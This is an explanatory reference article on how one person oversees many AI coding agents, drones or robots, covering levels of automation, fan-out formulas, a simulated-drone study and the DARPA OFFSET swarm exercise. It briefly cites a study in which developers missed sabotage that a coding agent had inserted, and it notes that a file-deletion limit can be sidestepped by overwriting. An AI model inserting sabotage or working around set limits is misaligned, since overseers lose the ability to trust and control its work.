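# Which decisions humans keep when one person supervises many AI agents

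## Supervising many machines, and the kinds of decision involved

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. One person can run several at a time. If a software developer is running fifty agents, any of them may stop at any moment to ask a question, such as which of two libraries to use, whether to delete an old table, or what to do about a failing test. If each agent asks one question every ten minutes, a question arrives every twelve seconds. If each answer takes a minute, one hour of the agents' work produces five hours of answering. The developer cannot make every decision, so the developer keeps some and leaves the rest to the agents.

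Most people run fewer than fifty agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly use coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. The most any of them had ever run was between three and eight, except for one who could hand small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even at these numbers they missed things, and would return to a session to find it had been waiting for an answer. In *Managing coding agents in parallel*, the vendor Superset reports that one person can reliably run five to seven agents, and sets a goal of 100 per person by the end of 2026. Superset attributes the gap to human review, since computing power for more agents is already cheap.

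A supervisor's span of control is the number of machines, agents or people they are responsible for at a time. Fan-out is an estimate of the largest number of machines one person can supervise with acceptable performance. As the span grows, it becomes less certain which decisions still reach the supervisor and whether the supervisor's answers change anything.

### Supervisory control

Engineers worked with this arrangement long before language models. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give a strict definition of supervisory control, in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means repeatedly measuring a result, comparing it with the target and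 correcting. Under manual control, the person does this. A driver who watches the speedometer and works the pedal is controlling speed manually, and becomes a supervisor by setting the cruise control. A coding agent also closes a loop when it runs a test, reads the failure and edits the code again.

The term comes from office management, where a manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy give the simple example of a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing door. At every level of sophistication, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, learns from the experience, and then repeats the cycle. The supervisor alternates between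 monitoring and small adjustments within moments, but applies lessons to plans only over long intervals.

One person may supervise many such automatic subsystems. Sheridan and Hennessy say that this supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information available. They also conjecture that as control extends over more levels and a wider span, the chance of losing control through an inappropriate action rises, unless subordinates interpret broad commands locally. On that view, a person can supervise many machines only by handing some decisions over to them.

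*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about AI agents. A person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so oversight becomes a matter of deciding where to direct limited attention. Much then depends on escalation, which means passing a decision from a machine to a person, or to a more senior person. Automated supervisors may help, which leads to the problem of scalable oversight, or how limited human judgement can supervise AI work that is too large or too hard for people to check directly.

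None of this settles which decisions belong to the person. In *Automation*, a short later statement, Sheridan concedes that the proper human role in each context remains difficult to understand even after the supervisor's functions are listed. He compares the search for a single model of that role to the search for a single model of management.

### Nine kinds of decision

A list of decisions is more useful here than a list of functions. The classification below is this reference's own, and it allows comparison between people whose tasks otherwise have little in common, such as a drone operator and a software engineer. The examples come from a household having its kitchen rebuilt.

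| Kind of decision | What it settles | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the work is for | The family wants room for two people to cook |
| Limits | What nobody may exceed without asking | Spend at most £20,000; no drilling before eight |
| Plans | The order and method of the work | Pipes first, then plaster, then tiles |
| Assignment of agents to tasks | Who does what | One electrician wires the oven, another the lights |
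| Routine steps | The small choices inside a task | Where to put a screw |
| Exceptions | What to do when the plan does not fit | An opened wall reveals a pipe that is on no drawing |
| Irreversible acts | Whether to do what nobody can undo | Knocking down the dividing wall |
| Stopping | Whether to halt the work | Somebody smells gas |
| Acceptance of the finished result | Whether the work is good enough | The family inspects the kitchen and pays the last bill |

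The kinds of decision overlap. Deleting a file is a routine step for a coding agent if a copy exists and an irreversible act if none does, and the agent may lack the information to tell which. Most of the nine kinds fit a step in the supervisor's cycle. Goals and plans belong to planning, limits and assignment to instructing, and exceptions and stopping to intervening. Irreversible acts and acceptance have no step of their own in the cycle, but they get separate rows because mistakes become hard to undo at those points.

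### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between person and computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Johnson reprints a version of its ten levels for NASA in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*. In that version, the person at level 1 does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the person may or may not follow. At level 5 it carries out its selection if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it has selected in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person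 afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

Level 6 is not defined the same way in every version of the scale. An earlier version gives the human "plenty of time" to veto an action, while the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives "a restricted time" before automatic execution. That difference matters a great deal to someone supervising fifty agents.

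A single level also gives little information about a system that makes many kinds of decision. A coding agent might edit files at level 7, reporting what it did, and wait for approval at level 5 before touching a live database. Describing an agent therefore requires both the kind of decision, out of the nine, and the level, which measures how much of that decision the machine takes.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens further divided the machine's part into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The National Research Council had made a similar division two years earlier, with an example that shows why the early stages matter. When software highlights two aircraft on a controller's screen and greys out the others, the controller still chooses what to do,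 but from what the filter has selected. Similarly, when a dashboard shows three of fifty agents as needing attention, the developer decides what to do about those three after software has ruled out the other forty-seven.

### Five ways to hold a decision

A person can keep control of a decision in several ways, which require very different amounts of attention. The most direct is to make the decision oneself, as when a developer picks a library and tells the agent to use it. Under approval in advance, which the literature calls management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits until a person agrees. Under a time-limited veto, the machine goes ahead unless a person objects before the deadline. This is one form of management by exception. In another, the machine calls the person only when a case falls outside set limits.

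A fourth way is to set standing limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of folders an agent may change, and let the machine act within them without asking. The person decides once, and the decision covers every agent and every later step. Lastly, the person can review what the machine did and correct or reject it, provided somebody can still undo it.

With many agents, the human effort these decisions require grows at different rates. Approvals increase with the number of actions, whereas one good limit takes no more effort to apply to fifty agents than to one. Review grows with the volume of output. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that a single user task produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At the average adult reading speed they give, 238 words a minute, that is 13 minutes of reading per task and about 11 hours for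 fifty tasks, not including time spent looking at the code.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, found that respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and tasks of low criticality shifted their preference towards management by exception. Adding agents increases time pressure and workload, so a supervisor who insists on approving everything when overseeing three agents may well stop doing so when overseeing thirty.

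### Nominal and effective decisions

Each of these arrangements formally assigns a decision to a person, which makes the decision nominal whether or not the person examines it. A decision is effective when the person has the time, information and power to change the outcome, and sometimes does.

Even professionals with the power to refuse a machine's action can lack the time and information to use that power well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, the instructions that permit a change of course, height or speed. The automation could act only with the pilots' consent. In every scenario, either the clearance held incompatible goals or the flight-deck automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially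 under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst on errors in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

Every scenario in that experiment contained a fault, so a pilot's silence counted as a miss. In real deployments, however, the approval rate alone does not show whether a supervisor who approves 99 out of 100 proposals is overseeing a very good machine or has stopped reading them.

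A supervisor may also lack the power to act. Johnson distinguishes authority, which is having the resources to perform a function, from responsibility, which is answering for the outcome. Automation often takes away a person's authority but leaves them responsible. They must then keep judging whether the machine is right, and may be unable to override it when it is wrong. David Woods named this the "responsibility-authority double-bind" in 1985. Lawmakers can create it unintentionally. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about an algorithm's failings put a human into the process, as if the strengths of each would combine.

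Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted malicious code.

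Better tools can help one person supervise more agents without closing this gap. When Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning screen and a dashboard for their agents, the developers' rate of completing tickets (small units of programming work) rose by 63%, and they supervised one more agent at peak, on average. Neither their sense of control nor their rating of how well they redirected the agents improved significantly. The tasks were short and the group was small, but the result suggests that supervising more agents is not proof of supervising them better.

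### What older fields can and cannot supply

Direct evidence on one person supervising dozens of language-model agents is recent and sparse, which is the main reason to draw on other fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace the "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is meant to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, turn to management instead, observing that Anthropic's advice for directing a team of agents (state the objective, specify the output, suggest tools, set boundaries) reads like a delegation manual. Their comparison rests largely on companies' accounts of their own systems, so it is weaker support than a controlled experiment. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*,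 weigh supervision against an alternative, human–machine teaming, for systems that use large general-purpose models.

The main difference is the range of things the machines can do. A lift door only opens or closes, and an autopilot's designers can write down nearly all of its modes, such as climbing, descending, turning and holding a speed. A language-model agent can attempt almost anything its tools allow, in any order. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all its possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. This weakens standing limits in particular. A minimum altitude covers every route an aircraft might take, but an agent forbidden to delete files can still overwrite one with a blank page.

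Findings about people should carry over to AI agents better than findings about machines. A person's attention is just as limited when the system they supervise writes code. The pilots' worst lapses came when automation did more than they expected, and an open-ended agent has many more ways to do that. Design rules are harder to transfer. The National Research Council advised that a machine should take less of the decision when a task's consequences are more uncertain and risky. It contrasted handing an aircraft to the next controller, which is predictable, with sending an instruction that a pilot may misread. With fifty open-ended agents, the same advice would leave more decisions to the person when they have the least time to make them.

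## One operator and four simulated drones

How many machines one person can supervise depends on how long each machine can run unattended and how long the person must spend on it when it needs attention. Robotics researchers combined these two times into a formula in the early 2000s. An experiment with simulated drones later showed how inaccurate the formula is when people fail to notice that a machine needs attention.

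### From neglect time to fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start with a simple robot that drives in a compass direction set by its user until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The longer the user ignores such a robot, the worse it performs on average. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it going again, including working out what is wrong and what to do about it.

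The rest is arithmetic. Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of that time, so it takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's attention. The person is fully occupied when these shares add up to one, which gives the fan-out (FO):

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine works alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, fan-out is 600/60 + 1 = 11. While the first machine works, the person can spend a minute on each of ten others and return to the first just as it needs help. The developer with fifty coding agents has roughly these numbers, so the limit by this formula is about 11 agents.

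Olsen and Wood use a different formula in *Fan-out*, FO = AT/IT, where activity time (AT) is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, until it stops or receives a new one. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it, because AT then equals NT + IT. Olsen and Wood changed the measure because neglect time did not match how users behaved. They had measured it by placing simulated robots at random points in a maze and timing how long each ran before it got stuck. Users stepped in sooner, either because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get round an obstacle.

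In their races, which had prize money for the fastest, each participant had 18 robots available. An average of 1.5 were active at once when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a path around them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1. The controls were the same throughout, so the sixfold difference in the number active at once came from the robots and the mazes.

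### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula holds only if the person reaches each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify two reasons why this fails (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones). Two machines may need help at almost the same time, and since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, the second machine waits in a queue. Or the person may not realise that a machine needs help at all, which is a loss of situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays together as waiting time (WT):

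FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Interaction time already includes the time a machine waits while the operator thinks about its problem. In the example above, 60 seconds of additional waiting cuts fan-out from 11 to 600/120 + 1 = 6, and 240 seconds cuts it to 600/300 + 1 = 3. The first minute of waiting lowers fan-out by five machines, and the next three minutes lower it by three more. With 240 seconds of waiting, the operator could supervise eleven machines only if each worked alone for 50 minutes instead of ten.

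### Four versions of the operator's job

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, most in the military or training as reserve officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each participant supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air-defence targets within set time windows. The drones flew themselves and started with assigned routes and targets. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, in which new threats appeared, orders changed and equipment failed. The low-replanning session had seven such events and the high-replanning session had 13, some less than a minute apart. Participants also answered a simulated commander's questions by text message.

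The software came in four versions, and three people used each.

| Version | What the software did | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text, with the next expected action | When to arm and fire; all replanning |
| Passive | Drew the same schedule as coloured timelines | When to arm and fire; all replanning |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes, such as moving the time of a strike | When to arm and fire; all replanning; whether to follow each recommendation |
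| Superactive | Drew the timelines, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds | Whether to veto each arming and firing; all replanning |

A companion paper, Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, places these versions at roughly levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Only the superactive version let the machine take an irreversible action on its own, and even that version could fire only within the standing limits of the rules of engagement.

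In every version, several of the nine kinds of decision were outside the operator's control. Commanders set the goals, and the drones handled the routine steps of flying. The operator received plans and assignments already made, and could reroute a drone or delete a target, but had to ask a simulated authority for a later strike time, and it might refuse. The operator always handled exceptions and decided when to stop a drone, using a button that sent it straight back to base.

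### What kept the drones waiting

Drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting without the operator noticing, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. This unnoticed waiting made up 63 percent of all waiting in the low-replanning session and 72 percent in the high-replanning one. Typically, a drone circled over a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a danger zone while the operator did nothing to redirect it.

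When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version. The smallest fall was in the superactive version, which took over the firing. This saved operators a good deal of work, but they still had to notice when a route or a schedule needed changing.

These percentages compare one calculation with another. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not show how anyone would have done with two or eight. It also measured unnoticed problems indirectly. The software logged mouse clicks, and the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was not engaged in any task. They might therefore have included problems that the operator had seen and was still thinking about.

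Under high replanning, operators performed worst with the active version, which gave the most advice. They became fixated on smoothing out the busy periods the software predicted, and kept asking for later strike times while neglecting current problems. Each recommendation fixed one conflict but could create another later. Under pressure, operators also treated all predictions as equally likely, although those for the next five minutes were far more reliable than those for ten or fifteen minutes ahead. By the revised formula, these operators could not effectively control even four drones. They still made every decision, but the aid changed which decisions they spent time on.

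Overloaded operators also had to decide which drones to neglect. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one drone circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets.

The 30-second veto is the clearest case of a decision that humans may have kept only in name. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could let a drone destroy that target anyway. Across all versions, operators wrongly destroyed seven targets in the harder session and one in the easier. Each operator was meant to have about three chances to make this error in the harder session, or 36 in all, though the actual number depended on how they had routed the drones. Users of the superactive version scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, yet made more of these errors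 than users of the passive and active versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. Legal requirements aside, they doubt that management by exception suits the release of weapons, though they think it may suit reconnaissance.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The differences in error between versions were not statistically significant, and users of the manual version, who had no automatic firing to rely on, also made more errors than the two middle groups. With three people per version, one careless or gifted participant could change the ranking. The number of replanning events had a significant effect on unnoticed waiting, but the version had no significant effect overall. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is better supported than any ranking of the four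 versions, because it draws on all 12 people and appeared in both sessions.

### Why trouble starts at 70 percent

Busy time, the share of a session an operator spends actively perceiving, deciding or acting, is a simpler measure of load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The basic fan-out formula allows for no spare time. In the earlier example, each machine takes 60 seconds in every 660, or about 9 percent of the operator's time, so eleven machines would take up all of it, while a 70 percent limit allows only seven.

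Queues help explain why performance suffers well before an operator is busy 100 percent of the time. Requests arrive at uneven intervals, and a busy operator has little time to catch up when several come together. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and task lengths are both random, the average wait is the average task length multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the share of time the operator is busy. If tasks take a minute on average, the wait is one minute at 50 percent busy, 2.3 minutes at 70 percent and nine minutes at 90 percent. The wait grows more and more steeply in this model, with no sudden change at 70 percent, so that figure is better read as a warning level than as a sharp limit.

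*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which 74 people supervised vehicles of different types. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because they directed their attention poorly. A simulation that included this relationship made more accurate predictions.

Having too little to do also causes problems. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated automated vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could handle brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to micromanage and passed on vehicles that did not need help. The amount of time an operator is busy also does not show what they are doing. In the drone experiment, users of the active version were busy, but much of their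 work was rescheduling that made matters worse.

### How well the formulas predict

Unlike the drone experiment, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) varied the number of machines. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. Any robot still inside when time ran out was lost. Teams collected more objects as they grew to about six robots, but teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best size was therefore between four and six.

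None of the four prediction methods predicted this range consistently. The formula NT/IT + 1 gave higher estimates when measured on larger teams, because neglect time (NT) grew with team size. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal. As teams grew, operators attended to the right robot on a smaller share of occasions. The formula with waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. Cummings and Mitchell offered that formula as an upper limit, yet people did best with more robots than it allowed.

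*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* likewise concludes, from mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the usual fan-out estimate. The difference depends on how the person's attention is scheduled and how much the neglect and interaction times vary.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that estimates of fan-out can also be too high, because neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work by itself with how long a person thinks it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. Suppose again that each machine can run for 600 seconds. A supervisor who trusts it for only 300 will return twice as often as necessary, and at 60 seconds a visit can handle six machines instead of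 eleven. A supervisor with eleven machines who expects 1,200 seconds from each, and plans visits on that basis, will leave each one idle for nearly half the time. A formula that uses only the machine's 600 seconds misses both losses.

Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common earlier ones in a study with human participants. Both earlier models overestimated, as the researchers had predicted, and the new one was more accurate. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new, less predictable test setting.

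*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes an escape-room game in which a player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work alone before turning to the next. The player then sees only projected paths and countdown timers, while the software counts how many robots are active each second. Because the robots are very simple, the researchers can calculate exactly how long each could have run and check the player's estimate against it. Such a calculation is rarely possible outside a game.

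Differences in measurement may partly explain the conflict with Crandall and Cummings. They timed neglect during actual use, so their figures already included people's early interventions. They also judged team size by the score it produced, whereas Perkins and colleagues counted active robots. Still, the results give little reason to treat any of these formulas as a safe staffing rule for tasks on which it hasn't been tested.

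One way to raise the limit is to command machines in groups, which anyone commanding a hundred robots has to do. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation reporting three experiments, Perkins (2025) finds that group commands increase the number of machines a person can run but make it harder to see what each one is doing or to redirect it.

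### Agents that are neither alike nor independent

The formulas apply to machines that are alike and work independently. AI agents often meet neither condition. One agent may be renaming variables while another redesigns a payment system, and a question from the second may take twenty times as long to answer. These differences are fairly easy to handle on paper, by adding up the share of the supervisor's time that each agent needs. For example, two agents that need 30 percent each leave room for four that need 9 percent each.

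Dependence between agents is harder to allow for. If one agent changes the format in which a program stores its data, five others that were writing code for the old format may need help at once. Their neglect times end together, and a queue forms for a supervisor who may not have known about the change. A supervisor's answer to one agent can also invalidate work that another has already finished. An average neglect time measured on agents working separately does not reflect either of these effects.

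Neglect time is also harder to observe in an AI agent. A map shows when a drone leaves its route, and Olsen and Goodrich's robot stops when it reaches a rock. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task can go on producing plausible code for an hour. Under the formula, its neglect time ended when it went wrong, but the supervisor may not find out until somebody reviews the code. An agent that stops to ask a question is easier to deal with, since software can flag it and often little is lost while it waits. But flagging questions doesn't reveal an agent that should have asked one and didn't.

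## A commander and a swarm of more than 100 robots

The fan-out experiments used small teams of simulated robots. From 2017 to 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed to let a small infantry unit send up to 250 air and ground robots into a city. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes the programme's manager, Timothy Chung, who wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander, rather than 100 to 250 soldiers with joysticks.

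The final field exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The evidence in Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) supports a narrower answer than the "Yes!" they give to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

### The mock town

The exercise took place in a mock town where the Army trains soldiers for urban fighting, with multi-storey buildings, kerbs, power lines and drainage ditches. Two contractor teams took part, and Adams and colleagues studied their own, which Raytheon BBN led. That team used small wheeled rovers costing about $3,600 each and four models of drone costing between $750 and $3,900. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, but sessions lasted one to three and a half hours.

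Printed square markers represented everything the robots had to find: hostile fighters, civilians, explosives, clues and the mission's high-value target. Each marker carried a code that a robot's camera could read. Some hazards also had Bluetooth beacons. A robot with the right equipment could "neutralise" one of these hazards by coming close enough, but the hazard might neutralise the robot first. A neutralised robot had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it.

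The commander stood in a second-floor room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the display as a model of the town with symbols for robots, hazards and current tasks. The commander could turn the model, enlarge it and reach into it with handheld controllers. Two people shared the job, usually one per session. Both had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years.

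### One command, step by step

Commanders gave most orders by choosing a "tactic". In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Adams compares tactics to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. A tactic sets a task and a few limits, and the software fills in whatever the commander doesn't specify.

For example, to survey the outside of a building, the commander clicks once to select the building and again to request the survey. A program called the dispatcher then looks for nearby drones with suitable cameras, enough battery and no other task. It picks four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to read the markers. If its battery runs low, it requests a replacement, which takes over the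 task while the first drone flies back so a person can change its battery.

The team also wrote a mission plan before each session that grouped tactics into phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The breakdown below shows how the work was divided for each kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Goals | DARPA, through the scenario |
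| Limits | Engineers, through default settings such as flying height; a safety officer, who cleared each session to begin |
| Plans | The team, beforehand; the commander chose when to start each phase |
| Assignment of agents to tasks | The dispatcher, unless the commander named particular robots |
| Routine steps | Each robot |
| Exceptions | The robot first, then the commander if the problem lasted |
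| Irreversible acts | The commander, by ordering robots to a hazard or sending a patrol that disarmed any it found |
| Stopping | The commander, by ending a tactic or recalling robots |
| Acceptance of the finished result | The commander, who looked for gaps in the search and ordered another look |

The commander may have had less control over plans than the table suggests. One commander said they could not really change a mission plan once it was running, so pressing the button decided only when the plan started. Sometimes a colleague even chose the tactic by telling the commander which building to survey, which left the commander with little to decide.

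The commander had more influence when handling exceptions and deciding when to stop. On 17 November, the commander loaded a plan meant for virtual robots but held it back until a colleague confirmed that it would not also launch the physical drones in the staging area. Later that day, drones of the oldest model began to fall in gusts of 28 miles an hour, and the commander began recalling the rest. The team never ran a session without a commander for comparison, so it is unknown how much such interventions improved the results.

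### When commanders picked robots one by one

Walker and colleagues report that the commander often tasked robots individually in the later stages of missions. On 16 November, the commander issued one tactic meant for nearly 60 vehicles. Within 50 minutes, the commander was sending out drones in groups of seven, and then rovers in groups of one to four. Neither Walker and colleagues nor Adams and colleagues count how many commands went to single robots.

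A robot's hardware or radio could fail without the dispatcher detecting it, and the dispatcher might then assign that robot to another task. So commanders remembered which robots had malfunctioned and chose working ones by hand. Some tasks also needed more precision than a tactic offered, such as placing a rover within about two feet of a hazard or bringing several robots to it at once.

The test setup was another cause. The team added virtual robots to the physical ones to make the swarm larger, and the dispatcher assigned both kinds without distinguishing between them. One commander had to find the virtual drones in the staging area and launch only those, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew on the ground.

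This commander felt "red lined" when continually picking robots, and both commanders said it added to their workload. Commanders also had to move close to the virtual model to select a robot, which left less of the town in view. Walker and colleagues concluded that they should probably have built the controls for individual robots first, then added group commands as the automation became reliable.

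### Estimating the commander's workload

The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, software trained in earlier experiments turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking load. The software then added a figure for visual load and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

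Over twelve sessions, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, or 3.1 percent, were in the overload range (Adams and colleagues report 3.2 percent). The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Overload was more common under pressure. On 16 November, when invited visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible, 16 percent of scores in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range.

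The number of robots explains little of this variation. One commander was overloaded in 9.5 percent of scores during a session with 26 virtual robots, held in a hotel conference room because of rain. The same commander was overloaded in only 0.5 percent of scores during a session with about 90 physical robots and up to 118 virtual ones. The longest overload came as the other commander tried to direct just 30 virtual robots while the network and software kept failing.

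The scores are rough. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual load with a fixed average from a model of a different task. That average could not rise when the display became crowded, although Adams and colleagues expected watching to be a main part of the load. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and stress probably inflated the estimates of physical load because it raises heart rate. The scores also don't measure how well a commander makes decisions, so someone who had stopped checking on the robots might still get a moderate score.

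### Could one person really do it?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can do this. In most sessions one commander sent all the orders, but had a lot of help. One colleague specified plans and tactics, and another set up the dispatcher in a separate area. Safety spotters stood in the town, and other team members changed batteries. Someone also had to wait for enough neutralised drones to land, then walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. Adams and colleagues don't say how many people were in this crew. Both commanders said that talking to other people added to their workload.

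The other contractor team divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles, including a swarm commander, who set objectives and plans but did not directly command the robots, and a swarm operator, who turned the plans into tactics. An Army training official told Steinquest that searching the site would take at least a company of soldiers, or one soldier with a fully developed swarm, but that comparison leaves out everyone who keeps the swarm running.

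On the main days with a single commander, the swarm exceeded 100 robots only when virtual ones were included; the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots. Virtual robots were easier to manage because they carried out their orders automatically and never blocked one another's way. The team fielded 140 physical robots only in its last session, when both commanders worked at once and split their area into east and west. Walker and colleagues count up to 226 physical and virtual robots under one commander, but note that many idle robots had in fact failed. According to the military news service DVIDS, the plan was for a six-hour mission over eight blocks with 250 robots.

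Adams and colleagues report that commanders successfully completed the missions, but Walker and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that one, write that the operator generally achieved at least some of the objectives each time. On 17 November the network failed so often that physical robots did little in the first hour and a half.

The printed markers removed one of the hardest parts of a real mission, which is judging from a blurred image whether someone is a fighter or a civilian. Once a camera had read a marker's code, the software looked up what it stood for. Adams and colleagues accept that less certain identification might add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact. No robot fired a weapon, so the exercise cannot show who should decide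 whether to fire.

It is also unclear how well anyone else would have managed. Both commanders knew the software's faults because they had helped build it, and their own team ran the evaluation. DARPA planned a later event at which a trained soldier would replace the engineers. In the interview, Adams calls the results a first step and not "a final solution". The results are good evidence that an expert with a prepared plan and a support crew can direct about 100 robots for hours, with short periods of overload.

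### Why group commands escape the formula

The fan-out formula assumes that each machine needs its own share of the person's attention. A survey tactic takes two clicks whether it sends out one drone or five, so the operator's effort depends on the number of tasks, not the number of drones. Walker and colleagues state that the formula no longer applies when an operator treats a whole swarm as one entity. They also describe cases of "neglect benevolence", in which a swarm does better if the operator waits before giving a new command, because the command would interrupt robots that are still adjusting to the last one.

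Commanding robots in groups gets around this limit only while each group can be handled as a unit. Suppose a group of ten drones works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention. By the formula, one person can handle eleven groups, or 110 drones. Now suppose one drone in ten develops a fault and needs a minute of individual attention just as often. Those eleven drones would take up all of the person's time, leaving none for the groups. Group commands reduce the time spent giving orders, but each additional machine can still fail on its own, which fits the way commanders went back to selecting single robots as faults mounted.

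### Later tests with many drones

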